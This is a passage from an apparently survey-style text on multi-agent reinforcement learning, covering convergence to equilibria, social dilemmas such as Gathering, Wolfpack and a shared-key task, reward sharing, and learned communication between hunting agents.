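They tested the multi-timescale method on 12 cooperative tasks and scaled the scores in each task from 0 to 1. Using different learning rates raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.40 for Q-learning and from 0.53 to 0.60 for PPO. It also beat pure turn-taking on almost every task.

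Nekoei and colleagues found that turn-taking itself beat independent Q-learning only on some tasks, whereas Su and colleagues found a consistent advantage. One likely reason for the difference is that Nekoei and colleagues set the waiting agents' learning rate to zero, apparently without giving the active agent extra updates, so each agent would have learned much less in total.

The multi-timescale method has three settings to tune (two learning rates and the switching period), while independent learning has one. Trying more combinations of settings gives a method more chances to score well, but multi-timescale Q-learning still did better on 7 of 10 tasks when each method was limited to 50 trials.

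### Settling for 7 when 11 is available

Agents that learn in turns are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. In the climbing game, if both agents start with C, the outcome is worth 5. One agent switches to B, which raises it to 6, and then the other does the same, which raises it to 7. Neither agent can then improve the outcome by changing only its own choice. Both choosing A would be worth 11, but they would have to switch at the same time.

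Learning in turns leads to 11 only if the agent that moves second starts with A. This happens one time in three when the starting actions are random.

Exploration can make the result worse. Suppose the column agent intends to play C but acts at random in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds. The row agent then earns $6 - 11.67\varepsilon$ on average from B and $5 - 3.33\varepsilon$ from C. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0.12, C earns more, so the row agent stays with it. The column agent also prefers C against a partner that explores this much, so the agents never leave the outcome worth 5. Keeping a partner's policy fixed removes non-stationarity, but an agent that averages over the partner's random actions can still suffer from relative overgeneralisation.

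The three estimating agents avoid this problem because their team's return has a single peak. Nekoei and colleagues note that in such cases, a policy that no agent can improve alone is the best overall.

### Learning as if partners will respond well

Jiang and Lu (2022), in *I2Q*, take a different approach to finding the best joint policy. All the agents learn at the same time, but each learns as if the others would respond to its action in the best possible way:

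1. The agent learns the value of moving from one state $s$ to another state $s'$ and continuing as well as possible from there. This value does not depend on which actions caused the move, so it does not change when partners change their policies.
2. For each of its own actions, the agent learns to predict the most valuable next state that could follow.
3. It then applies Q-learning as if that state always followed.

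If each joint action in the climbing game led to a distinct state, each agent would judge its actions by their best results and choose A. Jiang and Lu prove that if the environment is deterministic and has only one best joint policy, all agents reach it.

If several joint policies tie for best, each agent could pick its part of a different one. Jiang and Lu suggest breaking ties by adding small, fixed random bonuses to the reward. This only works if every agent uses the same bonuses, so the agents need some agreement before training.

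In one test, two to five agents each moved along a line. They earned the full reward of 1 per step only if they were all at the centre. A ring of other positions earned up to 0.3, and the positions between the ring and the area around the centre earned nothing. Independent and hysteretic learners always ended up with the smaller reward, while I2Q reached the centre. I2Q became less reliable when random movements were 40% to 50% as large as the agents' largest steps, but it still did much better than independent learning.

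| Method | Who learns | What each agent needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA2QL | One agent at a time | Its own experience, the shared reward and a schedule of turns | Agents spend most of training waiting |
| Multi-timescale learning | One agent quickly, the others slowly | The same, with a schedule of learning rates | Two more settings to tune |
| I2Q | All agents at once | Its own experience and the shared reward, plus a common way to break ties | Two more models to train per agent |

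### Turns with separate rewards

When each agent has its own reward, a turn cannot lower the return of the agent that is learning, but it can lower everyone else's. Take a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which both agents start by cooperating and earn 3 each. The first agent switches to defecting and earns 5, which leaves its partner with 0. The partner then defects too, and both earn 1. The total has fallen from 6 to 5 to 2, and training is now stable at the lowest total in the game.

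The turns may also never end, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Turns must end in a potential game, where a single function $\Phi$ tracks every agent's incentives. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define it for Markov games by the condition

$$\Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) = V_i^{(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})}(s) - V_i^{(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})}(s)$$

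When one agent changes its policy, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's value. With a shared reward, $\Phi$ can be the team's return. With separate rewards, a high $\Phi$ need not be good for the group. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma is a potential game in which $\Phi$ is 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, $\Phi$ is 0 when both hunt hare and −2 when both hunt stag, so it is highest at the worse equilibrium.

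Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma can make cooperation stable. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) study agents that remember only whether both cooperated in the previous round. For some discount factors and exploration rates, there are two equilibria: both agents always defect, or both cooperate only after mutual cooperation. The agents keep their policies fixed while they collect a batch of experience, then move their Q-values part of the way towards what they learned from it. The step size affects how often the agents reach each equilibrium, but not what the equilibria are. Smaller steps favour cooperation under some payoffs and defection under others, depending on how much better one action looks than the other.

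### Which games have convergence guarantees

Leonardos and colleagues prove that in Markov potential games, independent policy-gradient learners reach an approximate Nash equilibrium even if they all update at once instead of taking turns, provided their steps are small enough. Under their bound, halving the remaining error takes four times as many updates if the agents know their gradients exactly, and 64 times as many if they estimate them from experience.

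Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, reduce the second figure to eight with an algorithm that treats the game as a series of single-agent problems. The number of samples it needs grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 30 for five agents with six actions each, instead of with the number of joint actions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) extends finite-time guarantees for independent learners to games that are only approximately potential games.

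Potential games with finitely many states belong to the larger class of weakly acyclic games, in which some sequence of best responses by one agent at a time leads from any set of deterministic policies to an equilibrium. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) shows how agents can follow such a path without a schedule of turns. All the agents keep their policies fixed for a long phase while they learn. Each then keeps its old policy with some probability, even if it has found a better one. With two agents and a probability of one half, exactly one is free to change after half of the phases on average. The agents still need phases of the same length. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) analyses a version without this requirement.

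These methods may still stop at a poor equilibrium. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives an algorithm that also guarantees the best joint policy for agents with a shared reward.

Some independent methods also have guarantees in two-player games where one agent's gain is the other's loss. Nekoei and colleagues cite a proof that two policy-gradient learners converge in such games if one learns slowly enough relative to the other.

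No comparable guarantee covers all games. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) describes a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell about agents whose learning rules depend on everyone's current strategies but only on their own payoffs. For some families of games, no set of such rules always leads to the Nash equilibrium, because an agent cannot tell its game from others in which its partners' payoffs differ and the equilibrium requires it to act differently. The theorem applies to rules that change strategies smoothly and without randomness, so it does not rule out methods that search at random.

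Even where an equilibrium exists, finding it may take too long. Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to a class of problems called PPAD, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in that class. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) shows that finding approximate equilibria in policies that depend only on the current state is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players who take turns and see everything.

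Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, consider a weaker goal called no regret. An agent achieves it if its average return over time is at least as high as it would have been under the best single policy it could have used throughout. If PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, no efficient method can guarantee this for every agent in all three-player Markov games. If the agents don't know the game in advance, the number of episodes they need in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of players, whether or not PPAD problems have a fast algorithm. Both results hold even if a central program chooses all the policies, as long as each agent randomises separately.

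Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, present what appears to be the first independent method with a better than exponential guarantee for discounted games of any structure. It finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a mixture of joint policies from which no agent would gain by committing in advance to a different policy of its own. For episodes of $H$ steps, the error after $T$ episodes shrinks as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. With ten steps, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. Discounting limits how many steps matter, which keeps the running time below exponential. Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that, under an unproven assumption about how long PPAD problems take to solve, no independent method can run in polynomial time in every such game.

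## Agents rewarded separately in hunting and key-sharing games

Agents with separate rewards can all end up badly off, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating in that game takes a single move, but for two hunters or two robots it may require learning a long series of moves. They can fail to cooperate either because it is not in their individual interest or because they never learn how.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

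Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied both problems in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In their two games, a pair of agents moved around a grid for 1,000 steps per episode. Each agent learned independently, with its own deep Q-network and rewards.

In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a delay. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, but the second one leaves the attacker alone with the apples. The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful.

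In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, gets a reward. Each wolf gets $r_{\text{team}}$ if both are within the radius, and a wolf that makes a capture alone gets $r_{\text{lone}}$. Leibo and colleagues varied the radius and the ratio of $r_{\text{team}}$ to $r_{\text{lone}}$. Increasing either led to more captures with both wolves present. Part of the radius's effect may arise because a larger radius also counts wolves that merely happen to be nearby.

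Some wolves learned to find each other first, then hunt together. Others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner. Suppose a new prey appears after each capture, a wolf needs 20 steps to catch one alone, and its partner needs another 10 to arrive. Waiting then earns more per step only if $r_{\text{team}}/30 > r_{\text{lone}}/20$, so the team reward must be more than 1.5 times the lone reward. A larger capture radius shortens the wait, which lowers the team reward needed.

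A self-centred wolf hunts alone, which is a form of avoidance. In Gathering, however, the cooperative agents leave each other alone, while the self-centred ones attack.

To compare the games with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Leibo and colleagues treated whole policies as single moves. They took policies from conditions that had produced cooperation and conditions that had produced defection, played them against each other and averaged the rewards. This gave four payoffs: $R$ if both cooperate, $P$ if both defect, and $T$ for the defector and $S$ for the cooperator if only one defects. A game counted as a social dilemma if $R$ was greater than both $P$ and $S$, $2R$ was greater than $T + S$, and the agents had a reason to defect, which could be greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$) or both. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, which involve both. Wolfpack also produced Stag Hunts,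 which involve only fear, and games of Chicken, which involve only greed.

These payoffs don't reflect how hard each policy is to learn. With larger neural networks, agents attacked more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* attributes these results to the agents' capacity for complex strategies, although the experiment compared only two network sizes. A larger store of past experience reduced defection in both games, which is somewhat surprising because experience with a partner that has since changed can mislead a learner.

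### One key for two doors

A wolf can see its partner join the hunt, but an agent may also benefit from help it never sees. Malenfant and Richards (2026) call such help a "hidden gift" in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They named their test, the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains, in which people left goods at effigies for others to use.

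Two agents move around a 4-by-4 grid where each has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its door, and each earns another 1 if they open both doors within 150 steps. If the first agent to open its door keeps the key, it gets 0.5 and its partner gets nothing. If it drops the key and its partner uses it in time, each gets 1.5. Each agent sees only the nine squares around its position, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it.

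An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it and may earn a reward of 1 later. Even a purely self-centred agent therefore has a reason to drop the key, but it has difficulty learning that doing so can increase its later reward.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine methods, with ten training runs each. With every method, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random, which succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes.

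| Method | How it trains the agents | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX, QTRAN | Combines the agents' values into one for the team | Stopped dropping the key and earned little from their own doors |
| MAVEN | Trains centrally, with more varied exploration | Stopped dropping the key |
| COMA | Uses a central critic that compares each action with the agent's alternatives | Sometimes dropped the key, but training broke down |
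| MAPPO | Uses PPO with a central critic | Opened their own doors, then kept the key |
| SAF | Uses PPO with a learned communication channel | Opened their own doors, then kept the key |
| IPPO | Uses PPO separately for each agent | One dropped the key more often as the other did so less |
| PG | Uses ordinary policy gradients, with a separate critic for each agent | Sometimes dropped the key and occasionally opened both doors |

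Methods based on Q-values, such as QMIX, may have struggled with the long wait for a reward as well as with the hidden gift. In a simpler test with one agent, one key and one door, deep Q-learning never succeeded in more than 50% of episodes, even after an extensive search for better settings.

### Why an unseen favour is hard to learn

The agent that receives the key picks it up, opens its door and earns 1.5, so training strengthens those actions. It has no record of its partner dropping the key, and couldn't strengthen that action anyway, because an independent learner adjusts only its own policy. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, it also can't reward a partner that shares or punish one that doesn't.

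The agent that gives the key away has to learn from a reward that comes later, if at all. Its partner must first find the key, carry it to the right door and open it. If the partner opens the door after only 1 in 20 drops early in training, dropping the key earns an average reward of 0.05. That average changes as the partner learns, and falls to zero if the partner stops using the key.

Dropping the key too early can do more harm than dropping it later does good. Suppose an agent with a closed door would open it 40% of the time if it kept the key. Keeping the key is then worth 0.2, and the agent loses that by dropping the key unless it gets it back. An agent that did not distinguish early drops from late ones would benefit from dropping the key only if more than four in five of its drops were late.

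Malenfant and Richards therefore told the agents whether their doors were open and whether they held the key. Even with this information, COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and PG all did worse than random, so confusion about when to drop the key cannot be the whole explanation.

Telling each agent its own last action helped. The agents had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, so when the reward arrived, an agent could now remember having dropped the key. The PG agents then opened both doors much more often than random agents did, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. When the PG agents instead received their last eight actions in shuffled order, they almost never succeeded, so the order mattered.

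Independent training alone does not explain why the PG agents solved the task and centrally trained agents did not. IPPO also trains its agents separately, and it failed even with the last action as an input. The settings for the PG agents list a joint policy network, so they apparently shared parameters and were not strictly independent. They also relied on a fixed order of moves, with the same agent moving first at each step in the main experiments. When the researchers chose the first mover at random for each episode, the agents almost never succeeded. The fixed order may have determined which agent took the key first, much as the agents crossing a grid settled into fixed roles.

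### Correcting for a partner that learns

The PG agents' success still varied a great deal. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the collective reward, which depends on a partner whose policy keeps changing. They add a correction to the usual policy gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i) \;+\; \frac{\nabla_{\theta_i}\nabla_{\theta_j} J_c}{\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_j(a_j \mid o_j)\right]}\,\right]$$

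Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the parameters of the agent and its partner, $o_i$ and $o_j$ are what they observe, and $J_c$ is the expected collective reward. The first term is the ordinary update, and the second is a correction. The correction's numerator measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction in which its partner's policy should change to increase the collective reward. Its denominator makes the correction larger when the partner's final action is more predictable.

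The derivation moves a derivative from the partner's policy to the reward without a sound justification, so the support for the correction comes from the experiments. These ran for 26,000 episodes and gave every agent its last action as an input. All the PG variants reached fairly high success rates, though well short of 100%. The performance of ordinary PG agents swung widely, and extra encouragement to explore made little difference after the early episodes. The correction made performance somewhat steadier.

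The steadiest version was "self-correction", which replaces the partner's policy in the formula with the agent's own. It needs no access to the partner, but someone has to separate the collective reward from the individual one in advance. Two versions of LOLA, the opponent-shaping method that anticipates a partner's next learning step, reached similar median success rates during training but were less stable, and their median success over all of training was lower than that of ordinary PG. Since the best version does not use the partner's policy, these results do not show that the improvement comes from anticipating a partner's learning. The correction may work mainly by giving the collective reward more influence over each update.

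### How much reward agents need to share

Better memory can help an agent notice that cooperation pays. It cannot help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting really does pay more. One solution is to give each agent a share of the others' rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) work out how large that share has to be. Each of $n$ agents keeps a fraction $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that it ends up with

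$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. When $s^*$ is high, agents need to share only a little to make cooperation the best choice.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. After sharing, the payoffs are:

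- If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns $3s + 3(1-s) = 3$ and defecting earns $4s$.
- If the partner defects, cooperating earns $4(1-s)$ and defecting earns 1.

Cooperating is better in both cases if $s$ is below 3/4, so the self-interest level is 0.75. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, it is 0.6.

The level usually falls as the group grows. Suppose defecting earns an agent $d$, while cooperating gives the others $c$ in total. The agent keeps $sd$ if it defects, and gets back $c(1-s)/(n-1)$ if it cooperates. Setting the two equal gives

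$$s^* = \frac{c}{c + d(n-1)}$$

With $c = 3$ and $d = 1$, each agent can keep 3/4 of its reward in a group of two, 3/5 in a group of three and 1/3 in a group of seven. Targeted sharing can avoid this decline. If each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, that neighbour can give a quarter of its reward to the agent that helps it and keep the other 3/4, however large the group.

Sharing rewards cannot make cooperation the best choice in every game. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, hunting stag while the partner hunts hare lowers the pair's total, so hunting hare is still the better response even when rewards are fully pooled. Willis and colleagues exclude such games from their definition of a social dilemma, which requires cooperation to raise the group's total whatever the others do.

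### Estimates for games with many steps

For larger games, nobody can simply read the payoffs from a table. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the level by training agents:

1. Start with one agent, and add others until the game is full. Each has its own network and learns from its own reward.
2. Lower $s$ in stages, so that the agents share more and more, and continue training at each stage.
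3. Find the largest $s$ at which the group's total reward is not significantly below the best total at any stage.

Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding, because the agents have to abandon habits that they have already learned.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more remain nearby. If the agents pick every apple in a patch, none ever grow back. Groups of up to four selfish agents left enough apples for regrowth, but larger groups stripped the patches. Total reward averaged 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29% and gave about 12% to each of the other six. Willis and colleagues therefore put the self-interest level between 29% and 33%.

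In Clean Up, apples grow only while a river stays fairly clean, and agents that clean it have less time to pick apples. The estimate for seven agents is 0.25 to 0.29. After training with shared rewards, one agent in a recorded run cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

The estimates are rough because they rest on five training runs per setting. The best totals may also fall short of the highest possible. In Commons Harvest, a single agent earned more than seven agents did together, even with shared rewards. With fully pooled rewards, staying out of the way would have been cooperative, because the group would have done better if six agents had stood in an empty corner while the seventh used the policy it had learned alone.

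A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms give a reward of 1 to the agent that eats them, and green ones give a reward of 2 divided among all five agents. Eating either kind makes more of it grow. Over time, even a selfish agent does better by eating green, because it gets a share when the others eat the new green mushrooms. Agents that started in a full group still ate almost only red ones. Those that started alone and met the others gradually learned to eat more green ones. Adding reward sharing to this gradual introduction slightly reduced the total reward, so the agents had lacked experience rather than an incentive.

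### Hunters that did better without sharing

Sharing did much more harm in a simulated hunt. In *Sharing is Not Needed*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2021) trained groups of predators to chase a single prey that was also learning. A collision counted as a bite, and one bite in five killed the prey. Only kills earned a reward, and each predator received a penalty for its own movement in proportion to the force it used.

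The researchers varied how the predators divided a kill. Each predator's share was proportional to $(d_i + 1 - k)^{-\sigma}$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the kill, $k$ is the minimum distance and $\sigma$ is a "selfish index". At $\sigma = 0$, all shares are equal. At $\sigma = 2$, a predator at the minimum distance gets four times as much as one that is one unit farther away. At the highest setting, the predator that made the kill gets almost everything.

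Predators that were more selfish made more kills. Their kills rose steadily with group size, while those of predators given equal shares of the reward stayed flat or fell. When moving carried even a small penalty, the predators with equal shares hardly moved.

Predators that share the reward for a kill may free ride, which means enjoying the shared benefit while leaving the effort to others. Suppose a kill is worth a total of 6 to a group of six, and one more predator giving chase raises the chance of a kill by 10 percentage points but reduces that predator's own reward by 0.2 because of the effort. The group gains $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. With equal shares, the predator itself gains only 0.1 and loses 0.2, so it stays put. If it could keep the whole of any kill it made, and had a 10% chance of making one, it would expect to gain 0.6 for the same effort, so it would join in.

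The predators shared the reward for kills but not the penalty for moving. Under Willis and colleagues' scheme, agents share losses too, so the predator would bear only a sixth of the penalty, about 0.03, and would gain by chasing. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from this difference.

Free riding cannot explain everything, however. Zhao and colleagues took predators that had learned to hunt with individual rewards and trained them further with equal shares. The predators then made fewer kills, even when moving carried no penalty. The researchers conclude that coordinated hunting is not a Nash equilibrium when predators share rewards. But with equal shares and no penalty for moving, no predator gains by making the group less successful. The decline looks more like a failure of learning, since a predator that gets the same share wherever it stands can't easily tell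 whether its own move helped.

Each predator acted on its own observations, but during training its critic also used the others' observations and predictions of their actions, so the predators were not independent learners. The result shows that separate rewards can support teamwork, but it doesn't show that agents would learn to cooperate without information about one another during training.

*From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) reports the opposite result in a mixed-motive setting. Populations trained with shared rewards did better than agents trained separately with additional internal rewards, and the paper links this advantage to specialised roles. The two groups differed in more than who received the reward, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharing rewards.

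### When separate rewards help

Separate rewards worked in the hunt because a predator that chases the prey for itself also cuts off its escape from the others. In Clean Up, an agent that cleans the river mostly helps the others, so one that pursues its own reward leaves the cleaning to them. Separate rewards lead to avoidance when an agent loses more reward by helping than it gains. They can also lead to avoidance when helping would increase the agent's own reward, as in the key task, if the benefit comes too rarely or too late for the agent to connect it with what it did.

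Separate rewards also give an agent a clearer signal about its own actions. Suppose an action affects only the agent's own reward, and the rewards of seven agents vary independently by the same amount. If the agents pool all their rewards, the action's effect on what the agent receives shrinks to a seventh, but the random variation shrinks only to $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 38%. The agent then needs about seven times as much experience to detect the effect. If it keeps 29% of its own reward, it needs only about twice as much. This may be why agents trained at the self-interest level did better in Commons Harvest and Clean Up than both selfish agents and agents with fully pooled rewards.

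Malenfant and Richards tested each reward separately in the key task, using PG agents that knew their last action. With only the reward for opening their own door, the agents competed for the key and never opened both doors. With only the collective reward, they sometimes opened both doors, but much less often than when they received both rewards. The individual reward taught them what the key was for, and the collective reward gave them a reason to let go of it. An extra reward for dropping the key after use made them learn faster, but a penalty for holding on to it after use made them avoid the key altogether.

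## Hunters that share what they see and learn: the gains and costs of communication

In the key task, an agent could not tell whether its partner had already used the key. A message could have provided this information, but the agents trained with SAF had a learned communication channel and still kept the key after opening their own doors. One of the earliest experiments with independent learners had already shown that sharing information can help, have no effect or interfere.

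### Hunters that scout for each other

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, Tan (1993) simulated hunts on a small square grid. Hunters and prey moved one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and the prey moved at random. A hunter received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every move without one. It could see only a few cells in each direction, and it observed the relative position of the nearest prey, or a default signal if no prey was in sight. The hunters used Q-learning.

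Tan began with one hunter and a scout that moved at random and could not catch anything. The scout reported its moves and what it saw, and the hunter used these reports whenever it saw no prey itself. The farther the scout could see, the fewer steps the hunter needed to catch prey. With the scout that saw the least far, the improvement during training was too small to be statistically significant.

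Two hunters then scouted for each other, although either could catch the prey alone. Tan compared them with two independent hunters at three ranges of sight.

| Range of sight | Sharing hunters during training | Sharing hunters after training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Slower than independent hunters | No different |
| Middle | No different | Faster |
| Longest | Faster | Faster |

A hunter that could see only a short distance soon lost track of the prey it was reporting, so its partner rarely had time to learn how to use the report to catch the prey. The reports were accurate, but they gave the partner more situations to learn about and too little useful experience of each.

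### Sharing experience and policies

Hunters can also share what they have learned. Tan tried this on the same task with three methods:

- Both hunters use and update a single table of Q-values, which therefore receives twice as many updates.
- Each hunter keeps its own table, and the two average their tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps.
- After a capture, the successful hunter sends its partner the whole episode, as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The partner replays it as if it were its own experience.

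All three sped up learning over runs of 500 trials, and none was clearly better than the others. The hunters learned fastest when the episodes came from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. But independent hunters eventually did just as well, because each hunter could solve the problem alone and its partner's experience could only save it time.

Hunters can share a policy only if they are alike, but a hunter can learn from the episodes of a partner with different eyesight as long as it can interpret them. The methods also differ in how much data the hunters have to send. A hunter that sees two cells in each direction has 26 states, one for each of the prey's 25 possible positions and one for the default signal. With four moves in each state, its table holds 104 values. Sending the table every 10 steps takes about 10 numbers per step, while sending episodes requires at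 most one observation, one action and one reward per step.

### Prey that takes two hunters to catch

Tan's last task had two prey, and to capture one, both hunters had to be in its cell or next to it. Independent hunters learned to head straight for a prey. They caught it if they happened to choose the same one, but otherwise kept receiving the penalty for moving. Their performance fluctuated throughout training and never became good.

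These hunters didn't give up, unlike the predators that lost reward for lone attempts. A hunter received the same penalty for each step without a capture, whatever it did, so it had nothing to gain by staying away from the prey. Its difficulty was that it couldn't tell whether a partner was near the prey.

Tan let other hunters also observe their partner's relative position. They were slower than the independent hunters at first, but ended up catching prey in far fewer steps. Hunters that also reported what they saw were even slower at first, but eventually did best. Both kinds also beat independent hunters when there was only one prey, so choosing the same target was not their only advantage. Tan suspects that they learned better ways of closing in on it.

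The slow start comes from the number of states. If the partner's position can also take 26 values, a hunter has 26 × 26 = 676 states to learn about instead of 26, and visits each one a twenty-sixth as often on average. A second partner would raise the number to 17,576. The extra states help only if the best action differs between them and training lasts long enough for the hunter to learn the differences, which is why Tan's joint hunts ran for 10,000 trials. The benefit of more information may not outweigh the added learning, even when the information is complete. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) studied a grid-based hunt in which independent learners often beat centralised ones, although every agent could see everything.

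Much of the improvement in Tan's joint task came from giving each hunter a better view of its partner, which required no messages and left the hunter an independent learner. The partner's reports produced a further gain.

### How agents learn what to say

Tan decided in advance what the hunters would send and what it meant, but later researchers let agents work out their own messages. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes two ways to train such agents, which the early methods DIAL and RIAL illustrate.

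DIAL trains the channel with gradients, the quantities that tell a neural network how to change each of its parameters to reduce its error. Suppose a sender with parameters $\theta_1$ sends a number $m$, and the receiver then makes an error $L$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta_1}$$

The first factor measures how the receiver's error would change if the message were slightly different. The second measures how the sender's parameters affect the message. If a higher number would have helped the receiver, the sender learns to send a higher number in that situation. This feedback is very informative, but computing it requires access to the inside of the receiver's network during training, so the method is a form of centralised training.

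Gradients cannot pass through a choice between separate symbols in this way. RIAL instead treats sending a symbol as another action and reinforces symbols that precede high rewards. This needs no access to the receiver, but the sender learns only whether the reward was high or low, and something other than the message may have caused it.

A third early method, CommNet, gives each agent the average of the other agents' hidden states, the lists of numbers their networks use to summarise what they have seen. Gradients train the whole system as if it were one large network.

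### What a channel costs

Learned communication has to work within a channel's limited capacity. CommNet needs every agent to reach every other agent instantly at every step, but Zhu and colleagues describe several methods that need less communication. SchedNet lets only a few agents send messages at a time on a shared channel. ETCNet penalises agents for sending, and TMC stops an agent from repeating nearly the same message within a short period. TMC also stores earlier messages so that a receiver can use them when a new one is lost.

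Sending less information can also speed up learning, for the same reason that extra observations slowed Tan's hunters. *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2018) tested ATOC, a method in which agents decide whether to form a communication group with others nearby. When 60 predators chased 20 faster prey, ATOC's performance levelled off after 1,000 episodes, compared with 2,500 for CommNet.

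A new code also adds something that changes during training. Suppose the prey is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the sender says either A or B. After hearing A, the receiver should expect the prey on the left with probability

$$P(\text{left} \mid A) = \frac{\sigma(A \mid \text{left})}{\sigma(A \mid \text{left}) + \sigma(A \mid \text{right})}$$

where $\sigma$ gives the probability that the sender says A in each case. If the sender says A 90% of the time when the prey is on the left and 10% when it is on the right, the answer is 0.9. If the sender's learning reverses this habit, the answer becomes 0.1, and a receiver that still goes left on hearing A is wrong nine times out of ten. The prey's behaviour has not changed at all.

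Before the agents share a code, the sender's symbols are random, so the receiver does best to ignore them. While the receiver ignores them, the sender's choice of symbol doesn't affect either agent's reward, so the sender doesn't learn to send informative ones. Neither agent gains by changing alone, a situation game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. It resembles the case of the two robots that never lift the table.

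Communication can also make learning more stable. In NeurComm, another method in the survey by Zhu and colleagues, agents send their neighbours the probability that they will take each action. An agent that receives its neighbours' current policies does not have to infer every change in those policies from its own rewards.

A code that works for one pair of agents may be useless with new partners. For example, one pair may learn to use A for left while another learns to use it for right. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emergent Communication under Competition* that a learned code has meaning only between the agents that learned it together. They therefore compared learning methods by training each pair together and never swapping partners.

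### When a message changes behaviour

So far, both agents have had a common goal. Without one, a sender may have reason to mislead the receiver. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, use the economists' term "cheap talk" for messages that are non-binding, cannot be verified and do not directly reduce the sender's payoff. Such a message changes a receiver's behaviour only if it is informative, the receiver believes it, and the new belief makes a different action worthwhile.

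In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter should choose stag only if its partner will do so with probability above 0.75. Suppose half of all partners intend to hunt stag, and they all announce it. A fraction $x$ of those who intend to hunt hare make the same announcement. The probability that an announcement is true is then

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5x} = \frac{1}{1+x}$$

This is above 0.75 only if $x$ is below one third. If half of the hare hunters lie, the announcement raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.67, which is still too low to act on. Even if every hunter is honest, announcements have no effect on a receiver that has learned to ignore them.

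A hare hunter in this game gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it has no reason to lie. In the version where a hare hunter gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise, it gains 2 by persuading its partner to hunt stag. Honesty would not help in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who is certain that its partner will cooperate still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

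### Communication between agents with different targets

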